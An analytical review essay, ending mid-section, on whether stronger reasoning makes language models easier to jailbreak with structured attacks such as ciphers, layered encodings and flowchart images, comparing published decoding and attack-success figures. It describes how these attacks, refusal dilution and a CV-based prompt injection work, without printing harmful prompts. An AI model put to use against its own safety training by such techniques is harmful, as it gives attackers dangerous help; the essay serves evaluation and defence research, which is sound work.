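# Does stronger reasoning make language models more vulnerable to structured attacks?

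## The question and the steps of a structured attack

A structured attack on a language model is an input that hides a harmful request inside a code, a diagram or a layered format, so that the model has to work out the request before it can act on it. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that such attacks work best on the models that reason best. Others have found that reasoning makes models safer, or that it matters little compared with the effort a developer puts into safety. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

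A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. Pre-training comes first and gives the model broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model, partly by showing it answers to imitate and partly by rewarding outputs that people rate well. Safety training, a part of post-training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but usually doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison could often explain it, because its refusal is a learned habit that can fail on inputs very different from those in training.

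A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. This takes more computation per answer and helps most with mathematics, logic puzzles and other problems that split into smaller steps. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. The worry is that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to structured attacks, because it also helps them work through a cipher or follow a flowchart.

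A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Many leading models now resist most of the older kinds, according to Bengio and colleagues, but attackers keep finding new ones. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page, and this diverts the model from its user's task. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. Such tricks work because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *prompt injection is not sql injection*. Either kind of attack can be structured if the model has to decode, trace or assemble something to recover the harmful request, which the plain-English line in the CV does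 not require.

For a harmless example, suppose a user asks "How do I bake 2-18-5-1-4?" and explains that each number is a letter's place in the alphabet. The model has to decode the numbers as "bread", decide whether to help, and write a recipe that works. A weak model may fail to decode the numbers and reply with arithmetic. A slightly stronger one may decode the word but write a recipe that doesn't work. The steps are the same for a harmful request, except that the developer wants the model to refuse once it has decoded the request.

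### Three claims that sound alike

"Better reasoning makes models easier to attack" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start by observing that newer models can read ciphers that older ones could not, whereas in a later abstract, Handa and colleagues write that models become more susceptible to novel jailbreaks as their reasoning improves.

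The most modest version of the claim is that there is a capability threshold: some attacks work only on capable models because weaker ones cannot decode the input. A study can establish this with one attack and two models if it separately measures whether each model decodes the input and whether the attack succeeds. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) is early evidence of this kind. The weaker models of that time could not learn the harder encodings, and within a model family the more capable model had a higher peak attack success rate.

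The separate measurement matters because a low success rate can have several causes. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier version of the test. The smaller increase would be good news about safety training only if the models recognised the attacks. They might instead have failed to decode them, or the evaluator might have failed to understand obfuscated answers.

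The claim that more capable models are more vulnerable on average is a much bigger step. Showing it takes a wide sample of models, a wide sample of attacks that were not chosen for being hard to decode, and a capability score from an independent test. Evidence of this sort mostly shows the opposite trend or no clear trend. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) set language models to attack other language models and recorded the highest success rate that any attack reached against each target. That rate was lower for more capable targets, although four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their capability scores predicted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

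Neither study focuses on structured attacks, though. Both average over many attacks, and such an average depends on which attacks are included and can hide large differences between them. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models and found that the reasoning group did worse in four categories of attack, but by very different margins. The gap was 3.9 percentage points for one well-known family of role-play prompts and 32 points for a more complex attack, which succeeded 63% of the time against the reasoning models and 31% against the others.

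The causal claim is that better reasoning itself produces the vulnerability. A ranking of models from different companies cannot establish this, because the models also differ in size, training data and safety training. *StructBreak* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless bases its "competency-vulnerability paradox" on such a ranking. Testing the claim requires comparing two models or settings that differ, as far as possible, only in reasoning. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) comes close. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, on inputs with one to six layers of encoding. With one layer, reasoning appeared to help the model resist. With two or more, attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on. The success rate with reasoning on peaked above 65%, at three layers, while the rate without reasoning peaked at two.

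Even a clean comparison like this doesn't explain the cause of any increase in attack success. Reasoning may let the model understand inputs it previously couldn't, without changing its tendency to refuse. Or it may weaken refusal on inputs the model could already understand. The cause matters to a developer because it affects the remedy. If the model is only understanding more inputs, the obvious remedy is safety training that covers encoded requests. If refusal itself weakens during long reasoning, more examples of encoded requests may not be enough.

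The debate has three main positions. The first is that reasoning creates a new weakness. Nolan (2025) reported this view in *Fortune*, in *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, but the headline is based on a single attack, which buries the request in long stretches of harmless reasoning. The attack's success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning. The second position is that reasoning protects models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models reason for longer and found that attack success usually fell. The third is that safety investment matters more than either effect, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes from its own testing.

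These positions conflict less than they seem to. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If so, the value of reasoning depends on earlier safety work. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also make smaller open models more robust, but that it makes them less robust if the intermediate steps are exposed.

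### The steps as a product

For a structured attack to give the attacker anything of use, the model has to recover the hidden request, go along with it, and answer it well. As rates:

harmful and useful answers ≈ decoding rate × compliance once decoded × competence of the answer

The decoding rate is the share of structured inputs from which the model correctly recovers the hidden request. Compliance once decoded is the probability that the model responds harmfully to an input it has correctly decoded. Competence is the share of those harmful responses that are accurate and specific enough to help someone. Most attack papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked prompts whose responses a judge (a person or another model) considers harmful. This is roughly the decoding rate times compliance once decoded.

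Part of this has a precedent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that a model gives useful harmful information only when it is both willing and able to, and they scored responses accordingly:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but has no useful content. For structured attacks, the formula needs another factor at the front for whether the model finds the request, because a model that doesn't find it can neither refuse nor answer it.

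Competence needs its own factor because jailbreaks often make a model less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, and the stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Some of that loss is failed decoding, since the weaker model mostly went wrong at the cipher, before it got to the question. Multiplying the three factors can therefore count the same failure twice.

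The product is only an approximation, and the main reason is partial decoding. Suppose a model recovers half the words of a hidden request and guesses the rest. By the definition above it has not decoded the input, but it may still give a harmful answer, and this is how Handa and colleagues explain attack success rates that exceed the rate of full decoding. Write *d* for the decoding rate, *c* for compliance, *q* for competence, and *r* for the probability of a harmful and useful answer to an input the model did not fully decode. The exact total is then

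*d* × *c* × *q* + (1 − *d*) × *r*

and the three-factor product drops the last term. With *d* close to 1 the omission hardly matters. With *d* at 0.1 it can matter a great deal: if *r* were 0.2, the missing term would be 0.18, which is more than the product could reach even if the model complied every time and answered perfectly. So the decomposition is least reliable for weak models and very hard encodings, where the threshold claim gets its evidence.

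Measuring *d* is also awkward. The natural way is to ask the model, outside any attack, what the encoded text means. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) did this with ten open models of modest size, using harmful requests in three unusual spellings and a multiple-choice test that gave the models no chance to refuse. One small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the right meaning in 78.5% of trials for Arabic requests written in Latin letters. When it received these Latin-letter requests as prompts, it refused 5% of them, compared with 94% when they were in Arabic script. It almost never engaged with the Latin-letter requests, so the drop in refusals did not mean that it was complying. Across the ten models, the most common response to the rewritten requests was off-topic text.

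A model can evidently decode a meaning when asked and still not use it, so a decoding rate from a separate test may overstate how often the model decodes requests under attack. If so, the estimated compliance rate will be too low, and a model that merely drifted off topic will appear to have safety training it may not have. A refusal is some evidence that the model read the request, but a measure of reading that includes refusals can't be used to estimate how often a model refuses what it reads.

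### A made-up example

Take three invented models, each more capable than the one before, and leave competence aside for the moment.

| Model | Decoding rate | Compliance once decoded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

Model A has poor safety training, but most attacks on it fail because it understands only one input in five. Model B refuses far more often when it understands an input, but it still gives more harmful answers than A because it understands nearly every input. Model C understands slightly more than B and refuses much more often, which makes it the safest of the three. Vulnerability rises and then falls as capability increases, even though refusal improves at every step.

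Attack success rises whenever decoding grows by a larger factor than compliance shrinks. From A to B, decoding grows 4.5 times while compliance drops to three eighths of its earlier value, so their product rises by about 70%. From B to C, decoding has almost no room left to grow, so the drop in compliance lowers attack success. Because a decoding rate can't exceed 1, better decoding must eventually stop adding risk. Attack success then falls only if compliance falls. If C's compliance had stayed at B's 0.30, its attack success rate would have been 0.285, the highest in the table.

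A researcher who tested only A and B would conclude that capability makes models vulnerable, while one who tested only B and C would conclude that it protects them, even if both measured accurately. A's low score is also weak evidence of its safety in general, because an easier code would raise its decoding rate and could push attack success towards 0.8.

Real measurements sometimes have this shape. Zaremba and colleagues mention scenarios in which more reasoning at first raised attack success, which fits earlier evidence that a model sometimes needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's intent. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* found a similar hump by varying the difficulty of the encoding instead. Very hard encodings severely degraded the model's abilities, encodings close to plain text led to more refusals, and attack success peaked in between. The same model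 can therefore be on the rising side of the curve for one attack and the falling side for another.

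## Understanding the input: when a model becomes able to decode an attack

A model that cannot read a coded request usually gives a harmless reply, whether or not it has had safety training. If the next version learns to read the code, it can either refuse the request or comply. It may well comply, because its developer had little reason to train refusals in a code the earlier model couldn't read. This is the argument behind the capability threshold, or the threshold argument for short.

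The argument makes two assumptions, which are easier to see in the formula for attack success. With *d* for the decoding rate and *c* for compliance once decoded, as before, and *u* for the probability of a harmful response, useful or not, to an input the model has not fully decoded, the attack success rate is

*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

If *d* rises and nothing else changes, attack success rises by that increase multiplied by (*c* − *u*). If *c* and *u* are equal, learning the code makes no difference. So the argument assumes that requests the model fails to decode rarely produce harmful answers, and that safety training doesn't cover requests in the new code. Both assumptions hold for some models and codes and fail for others.

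### Two early demonstrations

The idea is about as old as the study of jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 harmful requests to several models and sorted the replies by hand into harmful answers, refusals and "unclear" replies, which were off topic or showed no understanding. When the requests were written in a common code, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 29 unclear replies, two refusals and one harmful answer. The stronger GPT-4 gave no unclear replies, 21 refusals and 11 harmful answers.

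GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed a harmless request in the same code, which is good evidence that it couldn't read the code rather than that it was being careful. One of its three intelligible replies was harmful, close to GPT-4's proportion of 11 out of 32. Three replies are far too few to estimate a rate, but this is the pattern one would expect if GPT-4 had learned to read the code and was otherwise no more willing to help. On attacks that needed no decoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo could be more vulnerable than GPT-4. One popular role-play prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 97% of the time and on GPT-4 75% of the time.

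A month later, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao et al., 2023) compared the same two models on a wider range of codes, in English and Chinese. It measured how often replies were valid, meaning natural and relevant to the question, and how often they were unsafe. With two common codes in English, GPT-4 had clearly crossed the threshold for decoding the input. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no valid replies, while GPT-4's replies were valid 86% and 94% of the time, and unsafe 55% and 73% of the time.

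Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models give less safe replies in code, but their own figures are less consistent. The table below covers the codes that both models could use to some extent, and a version of the attack in ordinary language. Each cell gives the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo first, then GPT-4.

| Version of the attack | Valid replies | Unsafe replies | Unsafe as a share of valid |
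|---|---|---|---|
| English, common code | 48% → 100% | 37% → 68% | 78% → 68% |
| Chinese, one common code | 52% → 98% | 39% → 46% | 75% → 47% |
| Chinese, another common code | 72% → 98% | 27% → 11% | 37% → 11% |
| English, no code | 100% → 96% | 38% → 71% | 38% → 74% |
| Chinese, no code | 100% → 100% | 36% → 53% | 36% → 53% |

The last column is a rough estimate because it assumes that every unsafe reply was valid and combines validity ratings on 50 replies per code with unsafe rates from a larger set. Still, in all three coded rows, GPT-4 was unsafe in a smaller share of its valid replies than GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Where GPT-4 had the higher overall unsafe rate, the reason was that it could converse in the code. In one row, its overall rate was less than half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, even though it gave more valid replies.

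In the rows without a code, both models understood the inputs, but GPT-4 was still much more likely to give an unsafe reply, so decoding can't explain all of the results. Yuan and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4 being better at following instructions in general. That may be right, but it is a different mechanism from the decoding threshold, and success rates alone can't separate the two.

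### Handa and colleagues' decoding test

The 2023 studies relied mostly on codes that are common on the internet, which a model can learn from its training data. Yuan and colleagues thought this was essential, and wrote that codes absent from that data "cannot work". Handa and colleagues challenged this claim in a paper they first posted in February 2024 and revised several times. Their main results cover four models that did not exist in February 2024, so those results come from the revisions. Two of the models were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two were open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

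Handa and colleagues first tested decoding on harmless text, which gave the models nothing to refuse. They took 20 ordinary sentences, half of them questions, and made a second version of each by replacing its characters with random ones. They then encoded all 40 items in each of ten codes: four common, three uncommon and three invented for the study. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had to decode them. Handa and colleagues report that the two models together decoded 45% of the items in common codes, 25% in uncommon codes and 16% in invented ones. Rates for individual codes ranged from just over 1% to 61%.

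Decoding accuracy was about 19% on the random strings and 42% on real sentences, a difference of 22.75 percentage points. A program that applied the rule of the code would do equally well on both, so the models were evidently using their knowledge of English to fill in what they hadn't worked out. They also did best on the codes they were most likely to have seen in training.

This affects how the threshold argument should be worded. The paper's title refers to competency "in reasoning", but a model can get better at decoding by memorising more codes or guessing words better, and neither is what most people mean by reasoning. A higher decoding rate on ordinary sentences shows that a model understands more inputs, but it shows better reasoning only if the test also includes material that can't be guessed.

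### From success rates to compliance

Handa and colleagues built their attacks from 50 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, and recorded a decoding rate and an attack success rate for every model and code. Their study is very useful because it measures decoding separately from attack success.

One invented code was easy for all four models to decode, even though it was new to them. On both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it had the highest success rate of any single code or tied for the highest. The four models decoded requests in this code at fairly similar rates, but their rates of harmful responses were very different.

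The two rates don't directly give compliance once decoded, because nobody published which of the harmful responses came from decoded requests. They do set limits on it. Take Llama 3.1 70B, which decoded 41 of the 50 requests and gave 27 harmful responses. At one extreme, all 27 came from requests it had decoded, and compliance was 27 out of 41, or 66%. At the other extreme, all nine requests it failed to decode also drew harmful responses. That leaves 18 for the decoded ones, and compliance was 18 out of 41, or 44%. In general, with *S* for the attack success rate and *D* for the decoding rate, compliance once decoded lies between

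max(0, *S* + *D* − 1) / *D* and min(*S*, *D*) / *D*

provided that both rates describe the same 50 responses. The range is narrow when the model decodes nearly everything, since there are few undecoded requests to be unsure about.

| Model | Attack success without a code | Decoding rate | Attack success with the code | Compliance once decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% | 39–41% |
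| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% | 63–72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% | 54% | 44–66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% | 88% | 87–98% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the easiest to attack, but not mainly because of its ability to decode. It already gave harmful responses 66% of the time in a control that left out the code. The code raised the rate of harmful responses most in the two commercial models, which had refused nearly everything in plain language. GPT-4o went from 0% to 40% and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 8% to 66%, while Llama 3.1 70B changed by only six points. A code can get around refusals only if the model would otherwise refuse, so the threshold argument is most relevant to well-defended models.

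The two Llama models make the cleanest comparison in the table because they share a developer and a generation. The larger one complied less, and the ranges don't overlap. This fits Handa and colleagues' remark that when two models decode about equally well, the larger one tends to be safer. They were referring to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but neither company has published its model's size, so the ranking by size is an informed guess.

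That remark does not hold on a different test set, however. Handa and colleagues repeated the experiment on requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. With the same invented code, GPT-4o had a decoding rate of 98% and an attack success rate of 77%, which puts its compliance once decoded at 77–79%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash the rates were 86% and 51%, giving 43–59%. For Llama 3.1 70B they were 86% and 62%, giving 56–72%. GPT-4o had gone from the most resistant of the three to the least, although the code was the same and its decoding rate had barely changed. How often a model complies once it has decoded a request therefore depends on the set of requests as well as the model.

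Part of the explanation may be that models refuse some topics much more reliably than others. On AdvBench, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 39 percentage points more often in its four most vulnerable categories of request than in its four most resistant ones. Fifty requests spread over 14 categories average three or four per category, so a different mix of topics could easily change the overall success rate.

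Chance adds uncertainty too, since with 50 requests, an observed success rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 54%. The ranges in the table don't include this uncertainty. They only account for not knowing which requests produced the harmful responses.

### Adding a second layer

Handa and colleagues' central result comes from layering one code on top of another. They tried a dozen layered variants, and the best raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 40% to 78%. They took this as evidence that models become more exploitable as they get better at decoding.

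The comparison shows that GPT-4o was easier to attack with a layered code than with a single one. But it can't show that competence causes vulnerability, because the model's ability was the same in both conditions and only the input changed.

GPT-4o decoded fewer of the layered requests (92% against 98%), as expected of a harder code, but it complied with 76–85% of those it decoded, up from 39–41%. The entire increase in compliance therefore came from the model refusing less often after it had decoded the request. The threshold argument doesn't explain this, because it only concerns whether a model can decode the request. The layering must have either weakened refusal or made the request less similar to anything in safety training.

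There is also some doubt about whether the effect is real. The increase on AdvBench, from 20 harmful responses out of 50 to 39, is too large to be due to chance alone, even allowing for the choice of the best variant out of twelve. But on JailbreakBench, the best layered variant succeeded 74% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 77% for the single code. Layering may help only with requests that GPT-4o is otherwise good at refusing, and the JailbreakBench requests may have left little room for improvement. Or the AdvBench result may depend on that particular set of 50 requests, and the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

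Comparisons among the twelve layered variants do support the threshold argument. On AdvBench, the six variants that GPT-4o decoded at least half the time succeeded at rates of 60% to 78%. The six it decoded 26% of the time or less mostly failed, with success rates of 8% to 42%. JailbreakBench shows much the same split. The model and the requests were the same across variants, so differences in safety training between models cannot explain the result.

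Comparing different models on the same input shows a similar but noisier pattern. On the layered variant that worked best against GPT-4o, the other three models had decoding rates of 8% or less. The attack succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 24% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 46% for each of the Llamas. Yet GPT-4o had been the hardest of the four to attack with the easy single code, which all of them could read. The threshold argument predicts this reversal, although the models differ in much besides their ability to decode.

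### Harmful responses to requests the model did not decode

Llama 3.1 8B did not fully decode any request in that layered variant, yet 46% of its responses counted as harmful. Similarly, with one common code, its decoding rate was 6% but its attack success rate was 72%.

The most striking example is Gemini 1.5 Flash with one of the uncommon codes, where it decoded 8% of the requests but gave harmful responses to 66%. Even if every request it decoded produced a harmful response, 29 of the 33 harmful responses came from requests it had not fully decoded. This puts *u*, the probability of a harmful response to an undecoded input, between 63% and 72%. With the easy invented code, the same model decoded 92% of the requests and again gave harmful responses to 66%, so at first glance, being able to decode the input made no difference.

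Handa and colleagues attribute these cases to partial decoding. If that explains most of them, the threshold is real but the decoding rate is the wrong measure of it, because a model can get the gist of a request and still score zero on a test that requires a full reconstruction. This is quite believable, given how heavily the models relied on ordinary English in the tests on harmless text.

Scoring may account for some of it as well. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response was safe without seeing the request. A response about some other unsavoury subject could therefore count as a successful attack even if the model had misread the question. Handa and colleagues checked 50 of the judgements against three human annotators and found reasonable but imperfect agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) They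 do not report how the errors divide between decoded and undecoded requests, so their check does not show how much scoring contributed.

The low scores of weak decoders are less reassuring than the threshold argument implies. Failure to decode accidentally protected the 2023 models from codes they couldn't read at all, but it often didn't protect the 2024 models from codes they could half read. Improving the decoding rate of a model that can already half read a code might add little to the danger.

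### Reasoning models above the threshold

The four models of 2024 were not reasoning models, so testing them showed little about what happens when a model writes out its steps and decodes almost everything. In the latest version of their paper, from October 2025, Handa and colleagues added gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading system. Both are reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The older models were much worse at decoding layered requests than single-coded ones, but these two decoded both about equally well.

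For gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate rose from 60% with a single code to 72% with the best layered variant. This result replaced the GPT-4o figures in the abstract that Handa and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, so their claim now depends largely on it. The evidence is weak because the difference is six responses out of 50, which could easily be chance. The 72% is also the highest rate among the dozen layered variants, several of which had rates of 60% or lower.

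The success rates also depend on what the judge counts as unsafe. Handa and colleagues say that the rates for gpt-oss-20b were high partly because its written reasoning contained harmful material, which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, often marked as unsafe. A reasoning model may discuss a dangerous request in some detail before refusing it. Whether that should count as a successful attack depends on whether the attacker can read the reasoning, as they can with an open model. Even then, a rate that includes such cases is not comparable with one for a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

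GPT-5 is the more informative case, and it suggests the opposite. It decoded between 72% and 82% of the requests in most of the layered variants, more than enough for the threshold argument to apply. Attacks that used a single code never succeeded. The most effective layered variant succeeded 8% of the time and had a decoding rate of 78%, so GPT-5 complied with at most about 10% of the requests it had decoded. Handa and colleagues call GPT-5 both the "smartest" and the most robust model in their study.

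GPT-5 read the coded requests and refused them because of what they asked for. A model that refused anything that looked like a code would also score very well against coded attacks, but only in the way that a system that does nothing is, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* puts it, "vacuously safe". To check for this, Handa and colleagues rewrote all 50 requests so that they kept their alarming words but asked for something harmless, such as how to neutralise a poison, and put the new versions into the same codes. GPT-5 answered these correctly.

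So a model can decode an attack without being vulnerable to it. In the formula, GPT-5 has a high *d* and a low *c*, so further gains in decoding would add very little to its vulnerability. GPT-4o also had a high *d*, but it complied with 39–41% of what it decoded in the easiest invented code. The two models differ in age, size, reasoning and safety training, and Handa and colleagues' data don't show which of these made the difference. They attribute GPT-5's robustness to the extra computation it uses for each answer, but gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, and it was among the easiest models to attack.

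### A threshold that moves

Each generation of models can read codes that the previous one could not. In 2023, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of Wei and colleagues' requests in another common code, and they suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow it. GPT-4o already could, decoding 98% of the AdvBench requests in that code. Attack success did not rise in proportion. It was 16% for GPT-4 in the 2023 study, while for GPT-4o it was 24% on AdvBench and 52% on JailbreakBench. The sets of requests differ, so all of these comparisons are rough.

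Recent models have continued to get better at decoding. Rivasseau (2026) reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that the newest commercial models can carry on coded exchanges in which the previous generation produced gibberish. Large and small models of the same generation also differ in this ability. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

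Handa and colleagues conclude from this that developers cannot train on every code in advance, because attackers can always invent another. Common codes worked poorly in their AdvBench tests. GPT-4o decoded at least 92% of the requests in three of these codes, but complied with roughly 10% to 26% of those it decoded. The researchers take this as a sign that developers had already included such codes in safety training. If safety training worked only by covering known codes, every improvement in decoding would create a vulnerability that developers could fix only after someone had found it.

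GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with that picture, since Handa and colleagues invented two of the codes that failed against it. Some of their examples may have been in its training data, because they had been public since 2024. The simpler reading is that a model can learn to refuse a request based on its meaning, whatever its form, at least when the model works out the meaning before answering.

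A developer's good result against a coded attack can go out of date even if no one changes the safety training. A model may have passed because it refused or because it couldn't understand the request, and the result carries over to its successor only in the first case. Wei and colleagues used an easy check, which is to send harmless questions in the same code and see whether the model answers them. If it can't, its score on the harmful ones is almost no guide to how a more capable model will behave.

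## Refusing once the input is understood: gaps in safety training or overload?

A model can understand a harmful request and still comply, as GPT-4o often did with requests in Handa and colleagues' easiest invented code. The two main explanations are that safety training never covered requests in that form, and that working out the request takes up capacity the model needs to recognise the harm.

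The two explanations lead to different expectations about stronger models, but they are hard to tell apart because requests written in an unfamiliar way are usually also difficult to read. Rivasseau combines them in a working hypothesis that a model loses its safety behaviour but stays helpful when a way of communicating is both unfamiliar and difficult enough.

### Gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues called the first explanation "mismatched generalization". A model learns to read and follow instructions from a much larger and more varied body of text than the set of examples used in safety training. It therefore has abilities that safety training did not cover, and it may answer a harmful request presented in a form that requires one of them. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) lists ciphers, images and non-natural languages among such forms.

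A gap in safety training can be partial. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about a third of Wei and colleagues' coded requests when it had to reply in the code as well as read it. The rate was 9% when only the request was in code and 6% when only the reply was. So GPT-4's safety training mostly held up against either change alone, but much less well against both together. Wei and colleagues suggest that the first words of a reply influence whether the model goes on to refuse, which would help explain why having to reply in code raised the rate.

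They described a second way safety training can fail, which they called "competing objectives". The prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe, for example by asking it to play a role. Many structured attacks also do this, which makes it harder to tell how much of their success comes from the structure.

### Overload

The overload hypothesis comes from cognitive load theory in psychology, which holds that people have limited working memory and tend to neglect secondary goals when the main task is demanding. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), a study of models that reason across several images, proposes that language models near the limits of their ability may similarly concentrate on solving the task and neglect safety.

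*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposes a related mechanism called "refusal dilution". A long stretch of harmless reasoning makes the harmful words a small fraction of what the model attends to, so the internal signal that triggers refusal becomes too weak. Dilution depends on the length of the reasoning, so even an easy task could cause it if long enough.

It's not obvious what an overloaded model would run out of. A typical language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token (a word fragment or a patch of an image), however hard the input is, so "capacity" is a metaphor until someone says how to measure it.

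Even so, the metaphor makes predictions. Let *R* be a model's capacity, *L* the amount that decoding the structure uses, and *s* the amount needed to recognise and refuse a harmful request. Overload occurs when

*L* + *s* > *R*

A stronger model has a larger *R*, or needs a smaller *L* for the same task. If two models can both decode an attack, overload should therefore be less of a problem for the stronger one. This contradicts the claim that competence makes models vulnerable. Overload can support that claim only if weaker models fail to decode enough of the structure to become overloaded, which is the capacity argument with a decoding threshold added. Mismatched generalization makes no firm prediction about stronger models. They can read more kinds of input, so whether they become more or less vulnerable depends on whether safety training keeps up.

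If decoding uses up capacity, a demanding format should also make models worse at harmless tasks, and a difficult puzzle placed beside a plainly worded harmful request should weaken refusal. If the cause is instead mismatched generalization, an easy code can be as dangerous as a hard one that is equally unfamiliar. Handa and colleagues' results with an easy code fit mismatched generalization better, since GPT-4o could decode nearly every request and was presumably not overloaded.

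Finally, if the problem is a gap, safety training that covers the missing forms should help a great deal, even if it doesn't make the model more capable. If the problem is overload, the same training should help less, though practice might still make recognising harm easier and so lower *s*. Large gains from training are therefore evidence for a gap, but they don't rule out overload.

### StructBreak

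In May 2026, Luo and colleagues published StructBreak, an attack on models that read images. They claim that models with stronger diagrammatic reasoning are easier to attack, which they call the "competency-vulnerability paradox" and attribute to overload.

The experiment used 100 requests from an existing test set, ten from each of ten categories, reworded to sound like part of a professional or creative task. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, broke each reworded request into a flowchart of several dozen boxes. The target model then received an image of the flowchart and an innocent-sounding instruction to analyse it. GPT-5 judged an attack successful if the response contained no refusal, broke safety rules and answered the original request. Each image was tried up to three times.

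The table gives the success rates for the flowcharts and for four simpler versions of the same requests.

| Model | Plain request | Reworded | Reworded, plus an unrelated photo | Reworded, as a picture of text | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 60% | 41% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29% | 38% | 37% | 43% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 38% | 28% | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19% | 49% | 66% | 70% | 95% |
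| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 55% | 37% | 29% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 70% | 78% | 77% | 97% |
| Average | 27.7% | 51.7% | 47.8% | 53.0% | 92.0% |

The flowcharts clearly worked on every model, but some of their success came from selection. Before the main test, an automated loop tried them on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and revised the ones that failed. Luo and colleagues write that they kept only flowcharts that had succeeded, although their pseudocode also keeps the last version when every revision fails. They therefore tuned the flowcharts to half the models in the table, and they describe no similar tuning for the simpler versions. The three models used for tuning average 94% and the other three 90%, so tuning to particular models can't explain most of the effect, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

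Thirty of the 100 requests asked for legal, financial or health advice, which many models are willing to give. This may be why the plain requests succeeded 28% of the time. With flowcharts, GPT-5 answered every request in those three categories and 80% of the requests for adult content.

### Which models does the paradox compare?

Luo and colleagues first base the paradox on the six large models. They describe GPT-5 (95% attack success rate) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (97%) as stronger reasoners that are the most vulnerable, and GPT-4o (93%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (82%) as slightly more robust. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ by only two requests out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the same success rate as GPT-5, though it is generally considered a weaker reasoner. Only Claude Sonnet 4's rate is clearly lower, which they attribute to stronger safety constraints. They ranked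 the models without separately testing how well each one reads diagrams.

So the paradox depends mostly on results from two smaller models that Luo and colleagues added later. The flowcharts succeeded 57% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16% of the time against Llama-3.2-11B. They conclude that small models can't process the flowchart deeply enough to become overloaded, and so fall back on their safety training.

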